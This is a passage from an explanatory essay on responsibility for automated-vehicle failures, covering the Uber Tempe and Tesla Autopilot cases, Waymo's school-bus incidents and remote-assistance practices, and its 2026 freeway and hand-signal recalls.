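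Tempe's police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, Vasquez, might face charges. Elish writes that news coverage began to focus on Vasquez as the cause once video of her looking down was public. She had no say in the braking delay, the decision to switch off Volvo's system or the removal of the second person.

The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had accepted a duty. "The defendant had one job and one job only," Brady told the judge, according to Newsday. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and knew the rule about phones. She also had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a clear view of the road and could have braked at any time.

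This reply is convincing about the phone. Nobody can stay perfectly alert through hours of uneventful driving, so it would be unfair to punish a supervisor merely for losing focus. But putting a phone away is easy, and Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez doing so. Brady's argument does not excuse Uber, which also accepted a duty when it chose to test unfinished software on public roads with one person as the main safeguard. Uber knew that some of its drivers used their phones and had the recordings to find out who. Elish's idea fits Tempe best as a criticism of how few people had to answer for the crash, and that criticism holds even if Vasquez was at fault.

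### A jury divides the fault

A civil court can assign each party a percentage of the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

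In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and placed most of the fault on McGee, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

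Tesla's lawyers said McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the name Autopilot misled people about what the system could do. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 Tesla video, later shown to be staged, that said the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

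Uber trained Vasquez to expect failures and paid her to watch for them, whereas Tesla sold McGee a product whose advertising suggested that watching was a formality. The argument that the driver accepted a duty to watch is therefore stronger against Vasquez. But the Florida jury examined Tesla's conduct as well as McGee's, which no court did for Uber and Vasquez in the Tempe case.

The verdict may still be overturned or reduced. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys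 general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to the $43 million in compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million, but Tesla would still be responsible for a third of the crash.

Other juries may not get to divide fault this way. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that Tesla has usually settled such cases shortly before trial.

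## The Austin school bus of January 2026: a remote worker's answer

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. In Tempe, the person who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes sat behind the wheel. A driverless taxi's software can instead send a question to someone in an office, who may be a thousand miles away.

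### A one-word answer

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the event.

At about 7:55 that morning, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. It was daylight and clear. The Waymo vehicle, which had nobody on board, was coming the other way on the undivided street and was the first to stop.

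Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the vehicle's right before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

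The software correctly stopped the vehicle at first, when four drivers did not stop, and it identified exactly what information it needed. This is close to the self-recognition that Emami and colleagues hoped for, but the remote worker misread the scene. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No", what the worker could see, or how long the answer took.

### Earlier incidents and the recall

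Waymo vehicles had been passing school buses for months. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The vehicle came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove round the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and down its other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

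Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a conflict between two rules. Waymo had programmed its vehicles to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the vehicles predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. The rule about keeping clear had overridden the rule to wait, which protects children getting on and off. It is obvious which rule should come first, but the conflict appeared only when engineers changed a different part of the software.

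Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then every vehicle had the new software, so the recall required no further work. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official's email to Waymo on 24 November, cites the district's count of 19 violations and asks whether Waymo had complied with the request or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, according to the district, five incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those vehicles may not yet have received the update. That explanation no longer held by mid-January, when the count reached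 24 and the district repeated its request, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that it has improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

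The event of 12 January doesn't match the defect in the recall, which made a vehicle move off to get out of the bus's way. This vehicle moved off after a remote worker told it that the bus's signals were not active. Even software that correctly puts waiting for a school bus ahead of getting out of its way will drive on if it relies on a wrong report that the signals are off. Neither agency has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker, so it is unclear whether Waymo mainly has a software problem or a staffing problem.

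### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote workers. One reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compares the people who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The replies describe much the same procedure at each company.

A vehicle sends a request to a remote worker when its software encounters something ambiguous. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a vehicle may also send one as an extra check, even when it could proceed confidently. The software stays in control and keeps working on the problem, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

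The request goes to an available worker certified for that type of task. Tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin clean, to finding a path round an obstacle. Workers at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up and view the software's planned actions.

The worker answers the question, approves the software's plan or suggests another. Motional, another robotaxi company, gives the example of a vehicle stuck in a crowded pick-up area. The worker might suggest changing lanes twice to get round the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

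The software then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and carries it out, delays it or rejects it. Waymo describes a vehicle that held back from taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Meanwhile, the worker returns to a general pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

If nobody answers or the connection fails, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. For example, an Aurora truck would pull off the freeway. Motional may send someone to the vehicle.

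A worker's answer can also affect later trips. Motional says path plans reviewed by its workers can become training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The figure is now about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. A remote worker whose reviews become training data is an annotator as well as an adviser. If a wrong answer entered that data unchecked, the software would learn the same mistake.

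### Advice the vehicle should refuse

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, says every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that the Austin event casts doubt on this claim.

The claim is most plausible for advice about where to drive. If a worker suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. In Austin, the worker instead answered a factual question on which the software's own estimate was uncertain. The path past the bus was clear, and driving along it was wrong only because the signals were active. The software could have rejected the worker's answer only by giving more weight to its own estimate.

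Whether it should have done so depends on the probability it assigned to the signals being active. Suppose that probability is 90%, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 encounters, the signals are active in 900, and workers wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and workers correctly answer "No" in 98. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 (about 16%) are wrong.

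Under Chan and colleagues' rule, if illegally passing a bus is 20 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the vehicle should wait whenever the chance that the signals are active is above about 5%. At 16%, it should keep waiting even though the worker answered "No". It could also ask a second worker. If the two workers' errors were independent, two "No" answers would cut the chance to about 0.4%, low enough to drive on. But they would not be independent if both workers saw the same misleading picture.

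These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published the real ones. If the software had started at 50%, a single "No" would have left a 2% chance, and proceeding would have been reasonable under the same rule. The main fault would then be that the perception system could not recognise flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight. In either case, waiting would have done little harm, because the vehicle had no passenger and could hold up only the drivers behind it, who had to wait for the bus anyway.

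### When a distant person drives

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, the distant person directly controls steering, braking or speed. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said it allows this. In its letter, Tesla calls it a last resort for moving a vehicle that has stopped somewhere awkward, so that nobody has to go and fetch it. A worker can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla's workers can also move the vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards with a single command, or change its route.

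The boundary is less clear than the companies suggest in their letters. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped vehicle to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, workers had used the tool only in training.

The table combines information from the companies' letters with the delay figures they later gave Markey's staff. One-way delay is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the worker.

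| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No |
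| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Tesla's missing figure matters most, because delay is most dangerous when a person is steering. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In its letter, Tesla also did not answer the senator's question about crashes and near misses in which remote help played a part. Motional said it had had none, and Waymo called the information confidential.

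### What the delay allows

Eleven days after the Austin event, another Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly between the front of that car and a large SUV. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in the opposite direction. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

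A remote worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the side of the street. The worker played no part in the braking and could not have helped with it, because of the signal delay. At 17 mph, a vehicle covers 7.6 metres per second. Waymo's typical delay for workers abroad is 250 milliseconds each way, so the vehicle would travel 3.8 metres while a picture of the girl reached the worker and a command to brake came back. With a worker at a US centre, it would travel 2.3 metres. Neither figure includes time for the worker to think.

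A person's thinking time adds more delay than the signal does. In the Tempe crash, the safety driver took about one second to respond after looking up. The table adds that second to the half-second of signal delay, and also shows a five-second exchange, which would fit Waymo's description of a typical request.

| Time before the vehicle responds | At 10 mph | At 17 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
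| Signal delay only (0.5 s) | 2.2 m | 3.8 m | 7.8 m |
| Delay plus one second to react (1.5 s) | 6.7 m | 11.4 m | 23.5 m |
| A five-second exchange | 22 m | 38 m | 78 m |

The first column uses Tesla's top speed for remote driving. Even at that speed, a vehicle with this delay would travel more than a typical car's length before it began to brake for someone who stepped out, so walking pace would be safer.

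Remote workers can therefore make decisions about things that stay the same while they think, as long as the vehicle can wait safely. They can judge whether a road is closed, which side of a parked lorry to pass, or whether a stationary bus is picking up children. They cannot decide whether to brake for a child who has just appeared, or how to divide risk between a cyclist and an oncoming car during an overtaking manoeuvre, because the answer would arrive too late. Collision dilemmas leave even less time. Any human influence on those choices must come beforehand, through training, rules and weights.

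Speed near a school is one of those earlier choices. At 7 metres per second squared, which Uber treated as the limit of ordinary braking, a vehicle with its brakes fully on needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph. The speed limit where the girl crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. A vehicle can obey the limit and still be going too fast for a street where children are getting out of cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will investigate whether the vehicle showed enough caution, given the time of day and the children nearby.

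The collision also weakens Waymo's reassurance in its recall filing that vehicles passing school buses could still detect and avoid pedestrians. That ability offers some protection, but a school bus hides children at least as well as an SUV does. Drivers have to stop for school buses because they can't count on seeing a child in time.

People at Waymo also had to decide how to answer the Austin district's request, and they had days to consider it. A remote worker responding to a single vehicle's request could not have made that decision. Pausing the service near schools for an hour or two each morning and afternoon would have inconvenienced passengers, and some of them might have travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. But the pause would have removed the risk from Waymo's vehicles while the company found out why its fix wasn't working.

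### When many vehicles ask at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 vehicles. That can be enough if vehicles need help at different times, but not if many need help with the same problem at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm before the vehicle went through. Waymo said afterwards that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and slow answers had added to the congestion. Vehicles stood still in the streets, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

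A queue can form quickly. Suppose 500 vehicles send requests at the same moment, all 70 workers are free, and each answer takes 20 seconds. The workers would need eight rounds, so the last vehicles would get their answers after two minutes and 40 seconds. Each vehicle may then reach another dark junction a block later and send another request. In practice fewer workers would be available, since some would be helping vehicles in other cities or would lack certification for that type of request.

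Stopping is a sensible fallback for one vehicle that can't determine how to proceed, but when dozens stop at junctions during a power cut, they block buses, ambulances and one another. A minimal risk condition minimises risk only in the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and a company that tests one vehicle at a time could easily miss the effect of many stopping together.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to give the software information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively. Requesting confirmation less often shortens the queue but also removes a check on the software's mistakes. In San Francisco, fewer requests would have helped, because the software could usually choose the right action without confirmation and lost time by requesting it. In Austin, the software had correctly stopped, and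 requesting confirmation made matters worse, but driving on without a request would have been just as bad. The better remedy there is for the car to keep waiting unless there is very strong evidence that the bus's signals are off.

### Markey's criticisms and Waymo's record

Markey's office criticizes the companies most strongly for secrecy. All seven refused to disclose how often remote workers help their vehicles. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would reveal trade secrets and isn't a useful measure of its software, because most requests resolve themselves. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, a figure that would exclude those requests, and Waymo didn't disclose that either.

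The published staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on how often workers answer requests from the cars. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while the fleet drives about four million miles. If they were always busy and each request took 30 seconds, they could handle about 1.4 million requests, or one every three miles. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they could handle one every 28 miles. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical ride involves several human answers or almost none.

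The error rate would be even more useful. Waymo says it measures its workers on correctness and handling time, so it must have some idea of how often they are wrong. It also says a worker who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. This may deter carelessness, but it treats the error as the worker's alone. Short handling times keep queues down, but workers who know they are being timed may look less carefully. The NTSB will need to find out whether the prompt, the picture or the time pressure made "No" an easy mistake.

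Markey's office also objects that Waymo is the only company with remote workers overseas. About half of them are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Waymo replies that they learn local road rules and that it gives its most complex tasks only to a team in the United States. The objection has some force because the duty to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road is unfamiliar in many countries. But the Austin event is poor evidence for it, since the worker was in Michigan and the question was about what the worker could see, not what Texas law required.

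The office's concern that the worker may have received outdated information over a slow connection is also stronger in general than in this case. The vehicle had already stopped for the bus and three cars had gone past before it sent the prompt, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the answer. Waymo says that network quality matters more than physical distance, and its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Its overseas delay is still two-thirds longer. At 17 mph, a vehicle travels about 76 centimetres in the extra tenth of a second each way, which would matter a great deal to a remote driver but hardly at all to someone answering a question for a stationary vehicle.

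The report is more persuasive about the lack of common standards. No federal standard sets a maximum delay, a minimum number of workers or an acceptable rate of wrong answers. Aurora's workers do 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's own best practice. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work was assistance rather than driving.

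Waymo's main defence is its safety record. In its letter, the company says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The figure is Waymo's own, but it is relevant to Markey's argument because those miles include any mistakes remote workers made. If remote workers had often sent vehicles into danger, serious crashes should have been more common. Markey's office gives no crash figures to counter it.

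The crash record is weaker evidence about deaths. The letter puts US road deaths at about 40,000 a year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there is about one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had one or two fatal accidents in 127 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The crash record also leaves out the Austin event and every other school bus violation that ended without a collision. A vehicle can pass many buses illegally and still have an excellent crash record until a child steps into its path.

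Waymo told Axios in December 2025 that its updated vehicles were better than human drivers around school buses. This could be true without being much of an achievement, given that five drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Testing the claim would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's vehicles met and how many they passed. Waymo could supply the number met from its vehicles' logs. The school district could help with the number passed, and with both figures for human drivers, because Austin's school buses already carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms.

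So far, Waymo has been penalized for the violations mainly through traffic tickets. The Austin tickets were for $300 each, according to Bot Mutiny. Even if the district had issued one for each of the 24 violations it had counted by mid-January, the total would have been $7,200. Waymo was then providing 400,000 rides a week. Fines that small give it little reason to keep its vehicles waiting for stopped school buses, so the pressure has to come from the two federal investigations or from the company itself.

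## Waymo's recall of November 2026: human instructions on the road

Drivers must follow the orders of a police officer in an intersection, even when the traffic light shows the opposite. Unlike a remote worker, who answers questions the vehicle sends, the officer gives orders unprompted, doesn't work for the company, and may never have dealt with a driverless car before.

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls over human instructions on the road. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other intersections where a person directs vehicles by hand. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

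### A hidden officer and a moving roadblock

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo vehicle followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests the vehicle moved off once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

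The freeway problem has no lasting fix yet. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes a software update on 6 November meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more vehicles drove into lanes that a construction crew had marked off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

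The next day, a Waymo vehicle came up behind a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In this manoeuvre, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more California Highway Patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across every lane, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens ahead for clearing debris or a crash. The Waymo vehicle tried to overtake and drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked the shoulder too.

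Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. A rolling roadblock has no cones or signs and isn't on any map, so drivers have to infer what to do only from the movement of a swerving patrol car with flashing lights.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, both for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, attributes the order to the roadblock, but the DMV's statement, which Rivers quotes, cites "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The incursions are the stronger reason because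 they kept happening and put at risk people working on foot behind a row of cones.

Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A nationwide pause made sense, since a weakness in recognising closed lanes would not be limited to one state.

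### From April to November

Waymo had already restricted freeway driving twice that year. Its June recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), gives the dates up to the end of June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Engadget, 2026) reports the return of public rides.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
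| 18 May | Seven vehicles in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The vehicles receive new software, and some return to freeways from 25 June |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 9 November | Vehicles enter closed lanes 11 more times |
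| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 17 November | News outlets report the nationwide pause |

The June filing gives two causes for the May incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus defect. In both cases, Waymo had programmed the vehicle to avoid one problem, and avoiding it took the vehicle somewhere it should not have gone.

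The same kind of fault could explain the roadblock. A patrol car swerving across the lanes is both a hazard and an instruction, and a planner that treats it only as a hazard will try to route the vehicle around it. This is a guess, but engineers could test it by replaying the vehicle's logs with the two priorities reversed.

Waymo's June remedy made its vehicles better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made the vehicles slow down when they might be in one. It also improved how the vehicles respond to emergency vehicles there, and let remote workers do more to help a vehicle that had already driven in.

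### What obeying an officer takes

The vehicle first has to detect the person. In the test of pedestrian detectors on European streets, the detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs parallel or appeared side-on. Officers directing traffic often stand still, and drivers on two of the four approaches to an intersection may see them from the side.

The vehicle must then judge whether the person has authority. A uniform helps, but road workers and school crossing guards also direct traffic, and anyone can buy a high-visibility vest for a few dollars. Position may be better evidence than clothing. Someone standing in the middle of an intersection while several lines of vehicles respond to their signals is probably directing traffic.

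An automated vehicle needs more than one image to interpret a gesture, because a raised palm and a wave can look identical in a still photograph. It also has to determine who the gesture is for. An officer may beckon the left-turn lane forward while holding back the lane beside it, and the two signals differ mainly in where the officer is looking and pointing.

A gesture recogniser's accuracy on single frames is a poor guide to how it would perform at an intersection. Suppose it reads 95% of frames correctly, takes ten frames a second and watches an officer for five seconds. If the errors were independent, it would misread at least one of the 50 frames in 92% of encounters. Taking the most common reading across all the frames would remove nearly all those errors. But if low sun hides the officer's hand in every frame, the most common reading will be wrong too. A useful test would therefore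 score whole encounters and use officers whom the software has not seen in training. It would also report separately how often the software reads "stop" as "go" and "go" as "stop", because the first mistake is far more dangerous.

In the collision behind the recall, the vehicle had detected the officer and followed the directions, but it apparently failed to retain them. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar flaw, since it discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed. An order to stop still applies when a passing truck hides the officer, so a vehicle's software needs to retain it.

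How long an instruction should last depends on what it was. An order to stop should stand until the officer releases the vehicle or has clearly left. A wave to proceed should expire within a second or two, because it was based on a gap in traffic that may have closed. A vehicle that missed the officer's departure would wait indefinitely, so it needs another way to end the stop. Asking a remote worker whether the officer is still there would be reasonable, since the answer changes slowly.

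Finally, the vehicle has to give the instruction priority over the traffic light and the map. If each of the five steps independently succeeded 98% of the time, the vehicle would still get about one encounter in ten wrong.

### When the instructions conflict

Suppose the traffic lights are working but an officer is clearing a jam after a concert. A Waymo vehicle faces a red light, and the officer waves the vehicle through. Its software gives great weight to red lights, so it plans to remain stopped. It sends a query to a remote worker, who sees the red light and also says to stop.

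A fixed order of priority would settle conflicts between instructions in advance. The officer could rank first, followed by the remote worker, the traffic light and the map. The officer should rank above the worker because the officer can see the cross traffic directly and may have stopped it, whereas the worker sees only what the vehicle's sensors send, after a slight delay. The worker can still help determine whether the person waving is an officer.

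Avoiding a collision has to rank above all human instructions, since an officer may not have noticed a cyclist entering the intersection. But the May incidents show that it is dangerous to give every kind of hazard avoidance that priority. A more careful rule would let the collision check keep the vehicle from moving, but would let it send the vehicle into a place that people have closed only to escape an immediate crash.

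Alternatively, the software can judge each case by weighing the possible errors. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that a real officer is waving this vehicle through, and suppose wrongly crossing would be 20 times as bad as wrongly waiting. Crossing has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and waiting has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the vehicle waits. If an ambulance is stuck behind it, wrongly waiting might be five times as bad as before. The expected harm of waiting is then 4.5, so the vehicle crosses.

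This handles the ambulance well but makes the vehicle hard to direct. An officer might wave two identical vehicles forward and see one go and the other stay, for reasons nobody standing in the road could know. Directing traffic works because drivers respond the same way to the same signal. With a fixed order, an officer can learn what the vehicles will do, and an investigator can check afterwards whether a vehicle followed it.

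Even with a fixed order of authority, the software must still decide how sure it has to be that it has seen an officer before giving that officer's instructions priority. That seems the right place for judgement. Developers and regulators can settle in advance who outranks whom, and the software can estimate the facts, such as who is waving, at which vehicle, and whether the way is clear. In the ambulance example, the need to let the ambulance through would be a reason to seek confirmation quickly, not to accept weaker evidence that the person waving is an officer.

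Any short list would leave some conflicts unresolved. Hogan asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go. Since November that could happen at any freeway ramp in California, where an officer's detour would contradict the DMV's order. Both instructions are reasonable, since the officer knows about the blocked street and the DMV knows about the vehicle's weakness. The vehicle should probably pull over before the ramp and get help, and officers would need to know that it might do this.

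### People who only look like officers

Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if someone other than a police officer waves it through a red light. That person could be a prankster, a robber, or a passer-by helping during a power cut. The passer-by has no authority but may still be right that the road is clear. A vehicle can treat such a wave as evidence about the traffic rather than as an order.

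Stopping by mistake is usually safer than going by mistake, and a worker without a uniform who signals "stop" may be warning of a hole in the road. But if a vehicle obeyed anyone who signaled "stop" and required proof only from those who signaled "go", anyone could trap a passenger by holding up a hand. People can fool or threaten human drivers too, but they have to fool each one separately. A gesture that sends one Waymo vehicle through a red light may also work on thousands of others.

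A vehicle could cross a red light at a person's gesture only if it also detects a second sign of authority, such as a patrol car nearby or other traffic obeying the same person. This would defeat many pranks, but the vehicle would sometimes ignore a lone officer who arrived on foot. Another approach doesn't rely on gestures. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency areas that automated vehicles must leave and may not enter, and a company can verify who issued such an order. This approach works better for a fire that closes several blocks for hours than for an officer who needs one lane to move immediately.

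### A recall as a lesson

When the Highway Patrol blocked the shoulder, it corrected one vehicle for a few seconds. Before the whole fleet can learn from a correction like that, people at Waymo have to review the event, decide what the vehicle should have done, and change the software. A software recall is therefore a slow form of learning from human correction. Engineers decide what the software should learn, whereas in SAGE the policy trains directly on the expert's action.

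Choosing how broad a lesson to draw from the roadblock is difficult. If vehicles learn only to stay behind Highway Patrol cars that weave across a freeway, that might not help with a single patrol car that straddles two lanes, or with another state's police. If they learn to stay behind anything with flashing lights, they would queue behind parked tow trucks.

The June recall shows that updating every vehicle doesn't guarantee a fix. All the affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June, but the fleet was entering closed lanes again by October. The update may still have helped, because Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, and the later incidents may have involved a different kind of closure. As with the school buses, the number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many closed lanes the vehicles encountered before and after the update.

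The counts are also misleading because vehicles with the same software tend to make the same mistake. The 13 entries that Waymo's filing lists for April and May happened on just three days, and Rivers reports that the three vehicles in November drove into one construction zone. Counting mishandled closures would be more informative than counting vehicles. Because the errors cluster, a simple safeguard could be to keep the rest of the fleet away as soon as one vehicle enters a closed lane.

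Tests of hand signals should use different intersections and officers from those used to design the fix, with trucks and buses hiding the officer for different lengths of time. They should also check that the vehicle moves when the officer signals it to go, since a vehicle that never moved would score perfectly on staying stopped. Showing that failures are rare takes a long run without any. If vehicles handled 3,000 hand-directed intersections correctly in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

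Public rides can't yet show whether the freeway fix works, because Waymo's vehicles are being kept off freeways. California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so the DMV will have to decide what counts as corrected. Waymo can test the fix by replaying past closures in simulation and building new ones on a test track. It can presumably also test on freeways with a safety driver, since the restriction applies to its permits for passenger service and driverless testing.

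## German law and its counterparts: who may decide and who answers for it

California barred Waymo from its freeways only after the company's vehicles had driven into closed lanes. Germany tried to settle in advance what automated vehicles may decide and who is responsible for them, through an ethics commission's report in 2017 and a law in 2021. The report and the law are clear about some choices, but neither settles whether a vehicle may hit one person to save two.

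### The ethics commission

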